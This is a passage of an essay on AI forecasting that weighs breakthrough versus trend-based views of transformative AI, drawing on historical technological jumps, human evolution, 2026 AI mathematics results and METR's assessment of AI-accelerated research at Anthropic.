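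Which chart is more useful depends on the purpose. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, for which only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, with an AI that tries to make scientific breakthroughs, for which even a low success rate could be transformative.

Lewis also thinks the way researchers measure AI may explain some of the apparent speedup of 2024. METR's easiest tasks are single actions, and its harder ones are chains of many actions. Errors multiply along a chain, so the same improvement in reliability per action raises scores faster on the harder tasks. Leading models reached those tasks at about the time the trend became steeper. Epoch's index took in many new benchmarks that suited reasoning models and separated strong models from weak ones more sharply. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. But if he is right, the two measures share a distortion, and their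 agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence that progress sped up.

Forecasters sometimes try to avoid the problem by measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The result still depends on how they extend the old trend, because a straight line on an ordinary axis gives a different number of years from a straight line on a logarithmic one.

### Can a breakthrough arrive slowly?

Kapoor and colleagues consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations can change than on what AI can do. In their view, anyone who notes that clinical trials are slow should then ask whether computer simulations or new regulatory procedures could speed up drug testing. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First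 Amendment Institute, 2025). They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply small effects.

On this view, an AI breakthrough could happen on a particular day without giving transformative AI a clear arrival date. Suppose a company released AGI tomorrow, and each year 10% of the organizations that had not yet reorganized around it did so. It would take more than six years for half of all organizations to reorganize. Economic statistics would show a gradual rise, much as they would if AI improved steadily and everyone adopted each improvement immediately. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, forecasters would have to choose a point on that rise as the arrival date.

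The strongest reply is that most of these bottlenecks consist of work that people do slowly, and a capable enough AI could do that work too, including designing the trials, writing the applications and running the companies. Established firms would not have to adapt if new firms staffed mainly by AI could replace them. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this kind of view to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the 2025 essay, also stresses that superintelligent AI could bring enormous changes. Institutions can also move quickly under pressure. In 2020, regulators authorized the first Covid vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery.

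This reply is most convincing for software and office work, where a new firm needs little equipment and few permits, and less convincing where the delay is physical. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, unless someone finds an earlier sign that predicts survival. The reply also depends on AI far more capable than the median person, so the first AGI could spread slowly even if a later superintelligence would not. AI still does badly at some of the work it would have to take over. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. That result could soon be out of date, but the physical delays would remain.

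We therefore can't tell from the shape of a curve alone whether the trend-crossing view or the breakthrough view is right. A sudden rise may come from a discovery, or from known methods that have become reliable enough to finish long tasks. A gradual rise may come from steady scaling, or from a single discovery that organizations take years to adopt. PaLM's success on Word in Context supports the trend-crossing view only because we know its developers kept the old design and used more compute. If they had also changed the design, the same jump in score could have been evidence for a breakthrough.

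## What do the history of technology and human evolution suggest?

For older technologies, we know what caused each jump, so we can check how often progress jumped ahead of its trend and how often a discovery was the reason. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, is one attempt to do this. The group last substantially updated it in April 2020.

### Ten jumps worth a century each

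The researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years, so the machine came 95 years early. The researchers counted jumps of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred or more as large.

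AI Impacts' researchers looked for cases of abrupt progress rather than choosing trends at random. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching for images of graphs with sudden rises, then studied cases for which they could find data. They usually assumed that the earlier trend was linear or exponential, and one of them judged whether each jump clearly broke with it.

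They found 88 substantial jumps in 38 trends, but most were in data too patchy for the jump to be very surprising. Only ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. The last column of the table gives the likely reason for each.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Egypt began building huge stone monuments |
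| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Engineers took a known technology across an ocean |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One famous engineer wanted a giant ship |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Backers kept trying after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany gave up accuracy and payload for range |
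| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes' range reached the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new design theory and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | Scientists discovered fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | Rockets' range reached another continent |
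| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Scientists discovered a new class of material |

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor closely followed a discovery in basic science. Grace (2020) noticed this connection in *Discontinuous progress in history* but could not tell whether basic science is especially likely to cause jumps. In most of the other cases, somebody decided to build something unusually large, or a steadily improving technology became good enough for a new use, so a large jump is weak evidence of a discovery.

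Some jumps were even predictable. A missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have forecast a jump in delivery speed once rockets could cross the Atlantic.

Superconductors are a much better example of a breakthrough. Physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year a related material did so above 90. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year, and after the jump it rose by 5.7 a year. Anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed both the jump and the faster growth.

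A discovery can also be very important without causing a jump. The researchers found no jump of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis when doctors began treating it with penicillin.

### What base rate does this give?

Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one clear jump of a century or more. Trends averaged about one such jump every thousand years, or a 1% chance per decade. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But it may have missed some jumps, because it studied certain trends over fairly short periods.

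The rate of jumps also depends on what people measure. Jumps occurred in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Among six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, only two had a substantial jump and none had a large one. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so the rate for single features is probably a poor guide to it.

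The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for all ships, had been growing more like a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The hyperbola also implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

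Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look rare in fields that move quickly. Explosives improved about fourfold in the thousand years before 1945, so a century of progress was a small gain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a century of progress is a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, which no invention could provide. The transformer's estimated 352-fold gain in efficiency would count as about two and a half years of progress. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI Impacts' data on chess programs and image recognition is therefore not very reassuring to someone forecasting three years ahead.

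The study gives us some reason to doubt that AI will leap a century ahead on a particular measure, but we can't use it to estimate how likely it is that AI still needs a discovery.

### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His remark is a famous example of an expert missing a coming breakthrough, but Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) defends it. Rutherford was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms, and he was right that this was a hopeless way to produce energy. The historian John Jenkin thinks he knew that neutrons might work better and hid this because he feared a terrible new weapon. If so, his remark is poor evidence of what the best-informed people believed.

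That same month Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, thought of a chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. In uranium, about 80 doublings would split a kilogram of atoms.

Szilard could describe what the discovery would do, but he didn't know which element would work. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he wrongly suspected beryllium and found little support for a research project. The patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. Physicists who ignored him had reasonable grounds, even though his main idea was correct.

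Segrè (1989), in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, recalls that he and Enrico Fermi's other colleagues in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934. They split the nucleus without realizing it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the fragments in December 1938, and over Christmas Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. Better equipment can explain why physicists could discover fission in the 1930s, but not why they took almost five years to recognize that they had produced it.

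The uncertainty shrank quickly after the discovery. AIP's *Nuclear energy chronology* records that by April 1939 teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission releases two or three neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. Most scientists still doubted that a chain reaction could be highly explosive, but in early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls realized that it could be in pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. President Roosevelt committed funds in the fall of 1941, Fermi's group started the first reactor in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

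Most of the remaining work was industrial. The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80% of this went to plants for making uranium-235 and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Planners could estimate how much material a plant would produce and when there would be enough for a bomb. There were still surprises, and in 1944 the designers had to abandon their first plan for a plutonium bomb. But scientists had already discovered that the nucleus could split.

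The first nuclear bomb was far more powerful than older explosives mainly because of physics. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, estimates that materials typically store about a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy by weight. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so she thought engineers could not have started with a feeble bomb and gradually improved it. A reader replied that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing a later American one with the power of 10 tons of TNT. Even that weapon was far more powerful for its weight than any chemical explosive.

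Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of an additional early bomb at about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500, not counting the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for every small improvement.

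In 1937, a forecaster could not have used any trend to predict when the atomic bomb would be built. By 1943, one with access to the Manhattan Project's plans could probably have predicted the date to within a year or two. If transformative AI still requires a discovery, the timing of that discovery may be just as hard to predict, but the build-up afterwards could be much shorter. AI companies already have enormous data centers, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build its plants from scratch.

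### Powered flight

To fly, people needed an engine with enough power for its weight and a way to control the machine in the air. Engines improved steadily during the nineteenth century, mostly because people wanted them for factories, ships and vehicles. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim tested a flying machine whose steam engines produced about 360 horsepower, and it lifted off its track. But Maxim had no good way to control it in free flight. Someone who treated engine power as the only threshold would have expected practical airplanes in the 1890s.

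In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright said that people already knew, to some extent, how to build adequate wings and engines for flying machines, but not how to balance and steer them. He and his brother Orville learned to roll their gliders by twisting the wings, which gave one side more lift than the other. In 1902 they linked the wing-twisting mechanism to a movable rudder, which stopped the glider from swinging the wrong way in a turn. They made hundreds of glides that fall, and only then built a powered machine.

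The Wrights' 1903 engine was mediocre, producing 12 horsepower and weighing about 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a 52-horsepower engine that weighed about four pounds per horsepower. It was nearly four times as good for its weight, but that was not enough to make his airplane fly. The airplane crashed into the Potomac River twice that year, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Historians disagree about whether the launching gear or a weak frame was to blame, so poor control may not have caused the crashes.

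Light engines were necessary too, since in 1850 the Wrights' control system would have been useful only for gliding. The airplane therefore could not arrive until a trend had made engines light enough and an invention had solved the problem of control. The brothers solved that problem in only about four years and with little money, once they had decided that it was the important one. Alberto Santos-Dumont got off the ground in Paris in 1906 with much cruder controls, so without the Wrights the airplane might not have arrived much later.

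The Wright brothers' breakthrough hardly shows up in records of speed. Their first airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, no faster than the best ocean liners averaged in 1909. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 that was worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump in 1956. Planes gained speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles or so without stopping. When one finally did in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump of 351 years. Ordinary improvement to airplanes produced that jump, while their invention produced none in the airspeed record.

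### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees diverged roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but no other species has written books or built reactors. Yudkowsky and others infer that a fairly small change can bring vast new abilities, and that the same might happen in AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls this the "hominid variation" argument and gives several replies to it.

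The change may have been mostly an increase in size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues turned brain tissue into a uniform liquid, counted the cell nuclei in samples of it, and found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A chimpanzee's has about 28 billion.

They also found that brains scale differently in different groups of animals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger, while the same increase makes a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. A rodent would need a brain of about 35 kilograms to have as many neurons as a person, whose brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms. The human brain has roughly the number of neurons we would expect in a primate brain of its size. If evolution did find a special ingredient, a good candidate is the dense packing of neurons in primates,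 which evolved tens of millions of years before humans.

The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because an African elephant has about 257 billion. Nearly all of those are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain most involved in reasoning, has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in a person and six or seven billion in a chimpanzee. But other researchers have estimated that pilot whales have about 37 billion cortical neurons. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, the number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation either. Counting cells also can't show whether the wiring changed in some important way.

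If size explains most of the difference, the comparison supports the trend-crossing view of what causes human-level intelligence. Arrival could still be fast, because a step that looks enormous in the history of life could be an ordinary one in AI. If a developer made a model 3.1 times as large, the ratio of human to chimpanzee neurons, and followed the Chinchilla rule by training it on 3.1 times as much data, it would need about 9.6 times the compute. That is roughly one year of growth in effective compute, though the analogy between brains and models is loose.

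AI Impacts doubts that more hardware would cause a sudden leap. If extra hardware brought unusually large gains, companies would have bought a lot of it long before AI approached human level, which would spread the gains over many years. Spending on training has since grown rapidly, which fits this argument.

Another reply is that natural selection had not been favoring the abilities we find impressive. It favors traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and chimpanzees could do both without understanding physics. Abstract reasoning may have improved quickly in our ancestors because it had only recently become useful to them. In that case, the earlier lack of progress doesn't show that it was hard to evolve. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they have less reason to expect a similar burst. AI Impacts infers that selection for human-like success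 could probably produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

Language and culture may also account for much of the difference. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years but started farming only about 12,000 years ago, and their brains did not get larger in between. Rockets and reactors therefore depend on knowledge that people accumulated over many generations. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but they succeeded about twice as often on tests of social skills, such as learning from a demonstration. Human adults, however, reason far better than chimpanzees about physical problems too.

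Under this explanation, the ability to learn from others may still be a decisive ingredient. Once each generation can keep nearly everything the last one learned, slightly better learners can end up with far more knowledge. Language models start with much of this accumulated knowledge because they train on what people have written. On this account, adding the continual learning they still lack looks more like the step that separated humans from apes than making them larger does.

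The neuron counts make a mysterious change in the human brain less likely, but they are far from ruling one out. Because only one species has developed science, we can't separate the effects of brain size, language and culture with much confidence.

### Is intelligence one simple algorithm?

The human-ape comparison is also one reason people suspect that intelligence depends on a single simple method. If a technology is simple, people may discover it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step could bring enormous progress. AI Impacts lists three reasons for thinking that intelligence is like this: evolution found it fairly quickly, the thinking needed to play Go may be enough for many other tasks, and deep learning may already be the right method.

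Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out that the argument from evolution has its own problem, because only intelligent beings can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve. Even if intelligence appeared on just one planet in a trillion, the beings asking would live on that planet. Crows and octopuses evolved complex learning separately from our ancestors. This partly addresses the worry, because it suggests that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck, but it doesn't suggest that evolution can easily get from there to human intelligence.

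In about 2018, AI Impacts judged the "one algorithm" argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The group said it would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often. It considered the wider question of sudden progress open.

Progress since then has strengthened the case for simplicity. Developers now use transformers for text, images, computer code and mathematical proofs, and reinforcement learning makes them better at many kinds of problems. A general learning method seems to need much less special design for each ability than many researchers once expected. But the engineering is complicated, and better data has also contributed a great deal.

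But this evidence mostly supports the version of the argument in which people already have the algorithm and need more hardware and adjustments. In that case, progress would normally be continuous. The transformer is the best candidate so far for a single decisive algorithm, and its advantage appeared gradually as training runs got larger.

The argument that AI needs a simple algorithm nobody has found has weakened, because systems built with known methods keep gaining abilities that such an algorithm was supposed to explain. Byrnes still expects one, and it could plausibly be what AI needs for continual learning, which current systems lack. If he is right, finding it could still cause a jump in AI capabilities.

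The later historical study provided little evidence that simple inventions usually cause jumps. The 2018 assessment mentioned about five confirmed jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 the researchers had found many more, but they had examined many more trends chosen because they looked abrupt. Of the ten largest jumps, fission comes closest to a simple discovery with enormous consequences, but turning it into a bomb took six and a half years and $1.89 billion.

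## If AI does the research, do breakthroughs become predictable?

Nobody could have predicted from a trend when physicists would realize that they had split the uranium nucleus. If AI systems did the research, how long a discovery took might depend mainly on how capable they were and how much computing power they had, both of which follow trends. Once a trend reached the level needed for good AI researchers, they could make whatever breakthrough transformative AI still required.

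Suppose the missing discovery has a 5% chance of coming in the next year. If that chance never changes, the median wait is 13.5 years, and the middle 80% of outcomes run from 2 years to 45. Now suppose AI doubles the research effort every year and the hazard rate doubles with it. The chance that the discovery still hasn't come after t years is then

exp(−h × (2^t − 1) / ln 2)

where h is the starting rate, 0.05 a year. The median wait falls to 3.4 years, and the middle 80% of outcomes run from 1.3 years to 5. Luck still decides the exact date, but the range is now narrow enough to be useful. The starting rate also matters much less. If it were ten times lower, the median wait would be about 138 years with a constant rate and only 6.6 years with a doubling one.

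All this assumes that AI has some chance of making the discovery, and that the chance rises in proportion to effort. If the chance is zero, more effort doesn't help. Mathematics is a good place to test the first assumption, because people had written down thousands of unsolved problems before any AI could solve them.

### 372 problems out of 4,000

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems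 it was given. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

Mathematicians had not expected some of these results for a very long time, if ever. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on a single line, and the model proved that none lie beyond a certain distance from it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought of this result as "complete science fiction". The mathematician Frank Calegari said no one had imagined a proof of it that did not prove the whole hypothesis too. (A proof of the whole hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.)

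Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a faster method for 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis said that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Researchers had assumed it to prove that many other problems are hard, which suggests few of them expected it to be false. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the proof came with a machine-checked version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

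OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's refutation ten days earlier, with no human input. As with the simultaneous discoveries that Ogburn and Thomas collected, the close timing suggests that the refutation had become nearly inevitable, unless news of one effort prompted the other. Even if it was nearly inevitable, hardly anyone outside the companies could have known that.

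### Can forecasters predict the total?

If each problem had an independent 9.3% chance, a second batch of 4,000 similar problems would almost certainly yield about 335 to 410 results. A forecaster could predict the number of results well without knowing which problems would produce them.

The real total would be harder to predict because the results depend on one another. The model's proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results in the release, and four other papers use the result about the zeta function. The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, about five times as high.

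For transformative AI, the total matters only if there are many ways to get what is missing. Suppose ten different ideas could each give AI continual learning, and AI researchers had an independent 9% chance of getting each one to work. The chance of at least one working would be about 61%. If all ten depended on the same unsolved problem, that chance would stay close to 9%.

Attempts at mathematical results are also cheap. The average result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. Even if failures cost as much as successes, 4,000 attempts would cost at most about $4 million. Testing a new way of training AI requires training a model, and if a run on the scale of GPT-3 costs $200,000, 4,000 runs would cost $800 million. Companies can test most ideas on much smaller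 models, but small tests understate the benefits of ideas that work better at scale, like the transformer. More AI researchers will therefore not raise the hazard rate proportionally unless they also have more computing power for experiments.

It is less clear how original the proofs are. Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favorite tricks in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Most of what mathematicians have described so far sounds like familiar ideas combined extremely well, which is the kind of discovery that MacIntyre excluded from Popper's argument. The mathematics results are very encouraging if continual learning needs only a clever combination of known methods, but they provide less evidence about whether AI could invent a concept as new as the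 wheel once was.

Solving some problems may make later ones easier. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 sets of results could do new things with them.

### Can AI choose what to work on?

People had already stated every problem that OpenAI gave its model. Someone looking for the missing ingredient of AGI also has to decide which questions are worth months of work, and no computer can check that decision.

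*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment on AI safety research. It asked models to pick the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only the judgments they felt strongly about. The paper estimates that another human expert would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*), and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

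With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score ten points either way, so the newer models may not be worse than Fable 5. The answers counted as right are also only the researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which turned out better. A model with unusually good judgment could therefore score badly by disagreeing with the experts. But the scores don't show the models' judgment improving as fast as their mathematics.

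AI did better in an internal Anthropic measurement, according to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal essay. The company compared researchers' next steps in real research sessions with steps proposed by AI. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was rated better in 50% of cases, and a Mythos model's in 60%. Choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, because the researcher has already set the goal, and that may explain much of the difference from TASTE.

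AI does better when it can measure its own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, without making the model less capable. The agents succeeded on all ten. Public benchmarks already existed for these behaviors, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again.

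Many questions in AI research can be answered with a score. For example, researchers can measure whether a new network design reduces a model's error for the same compute, so an AI with weak judgment could compensate by trying more designs. Continual learning is harder to score, because the obvious test is whether a model gets better at a job over several months. An AI could run shorter tests, but it would have to judge whether success on them predicted improvement over those months.

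### Has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

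According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

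METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. The benchmark scores are therefore the main public evidence, and Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.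 The 80% figure is even weaker evidence, because METR had to judge what would have happened without AI and could not publish its reasons.

For overall progress to double in speed, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers improve algorithms, but effective compute also grows because training runs get larger. If Genewein and colleagues' growth rates applied to Anthropic, physical compute would grow 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. To double the overall rate on a logarithmic scale without faster growth in physical compute, algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast as before. Cotra's own range is about two to three times.

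Research on algorithms needs compute for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labor, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast, close to the 12-fold speedup that staff informally report. The agreement is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them, and her calculation starts from METR's uncertain estimate.

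### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, the chance of so large a speedup by November 2026 had been less than 4%. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

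They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" along a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending a graph of the share of Anthropic's research that has been automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. None of these extrapolations assumes that automation will speed up progress further.

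The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the old model. The team kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. This is a sensible way to update if the model is basically right, but it keeps all the model's other assumptions. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, that is a reason to doubt those assumptions too. In the typical simulation the team kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Given the TASTE scores, that is hard to believe of public models, although Anthropic's internal ones may be better.

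METR's estimate could also be too high. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

A year of doubled progress could come from one large jump followed by a return to the old rate, or from a lasting increase in speed. Mowshowitz says the public models alone could support a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, but he thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule that out. If he is wrong, the straight-line forecasts for 2027 are too early, because they assume the recent rate will last.

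### The feedback loop

Faster research would greatly speed up progress if each improvement in AI made the next one easier to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The weakest stage limits the strength of the whole loop.

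Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop must be to keep accelerating without more people or compute. In their basic model, the condition is

s + a × b > 1

Here b is the percentage by which AI's capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient, and a is the percentage by which researchers' yearly improvements rise when capabilities rise by 1%. The term s is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. It would be 1 if each advance left the next percentage gain as easy to find, but ideas usually get harder to find, so s is normally well below 1. If s is 0.3, a × b has to exceed 0.7 for progress to keep accelerating. Below that level, AI still speeds up research, but progress gradually slows unless companies keep adding people or compute. Automating all of AI research would therefore not guarantee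 that progress keeps accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports suggested an actual gain of about 9%. Over ten points, those rates compound to a fourfold and a 2.4-fold gain, respectively. The team stressed that both numbers were very uncertain and that the effect seemed to be getting stronger.

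METR's assessment led Davidson to revise his view of each stage. He now thinks more capable AI supplies much more research labor than he had believed, because a two-year gain in capability seems to have produced a great deal of it. Some of the acceleration may have come from AI progress becoming easier, which would make the last stage a bit stronger. He changed his mind least about the middle stage. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor is nearly useless by itself. But a shortage of compute could still cap the speedup later, perhaps at several times today's pace. Davidson now thinks continued acceleration is more likely than he did before, but that it "could still go either way".

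### When algorithms need more compute

The compute limit would be especially serious if new algorithms improved results only in larger training runs, as the transformer largely did. AI researchers might then discover excellent methods years before anyone had enough compute to use them fully.

A small model shows what would happen. Let one unit be a year of progress at the old rate. A is the ability that the best known methods would give with unlimited compute, and C is the highest ability that today's compute allows. Actual ability is whichever is lower:

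ability = min(A, C)

At the start, A is 0 and C is 3, because companies have more compute than their methods can fully use. Growth in compute raises C by one unit a year. AI doubles the pace of research every year, so A rises by 2 units in the first year, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and 16 in the fourth.

| End of year | Methods (A) | Compute limit (C) | Ability | Gain during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
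| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Progress accelerates for two years and then falls back to the old rate, even though research is moving faster than ever. If C starts at 10 instead of 3, ability rises from 2 to 6, then 13, then 14, so the slowdown comes about a year later and at a much higher level.

Progress in the first year is twice the old rate in both cases, so a single year of doubled progress at Anthropic can't show how much room is left before compute becomes the limit. If a superhuman AI researcher needs an ability of 5, it arrives by the end of the second year in either case. If it needs 12, it arrives in under three years when C starts at 10, but in nine years when C starts at 3. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several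 specific ones.

The model's assumptions are stricter than reality. Some new methods, such as better training data, help at any scale, so progress would probably not fall all the way back to the growth rate of compute. Revenue from more capable AI could also pay for more chips, although building factories and power plants takes years.

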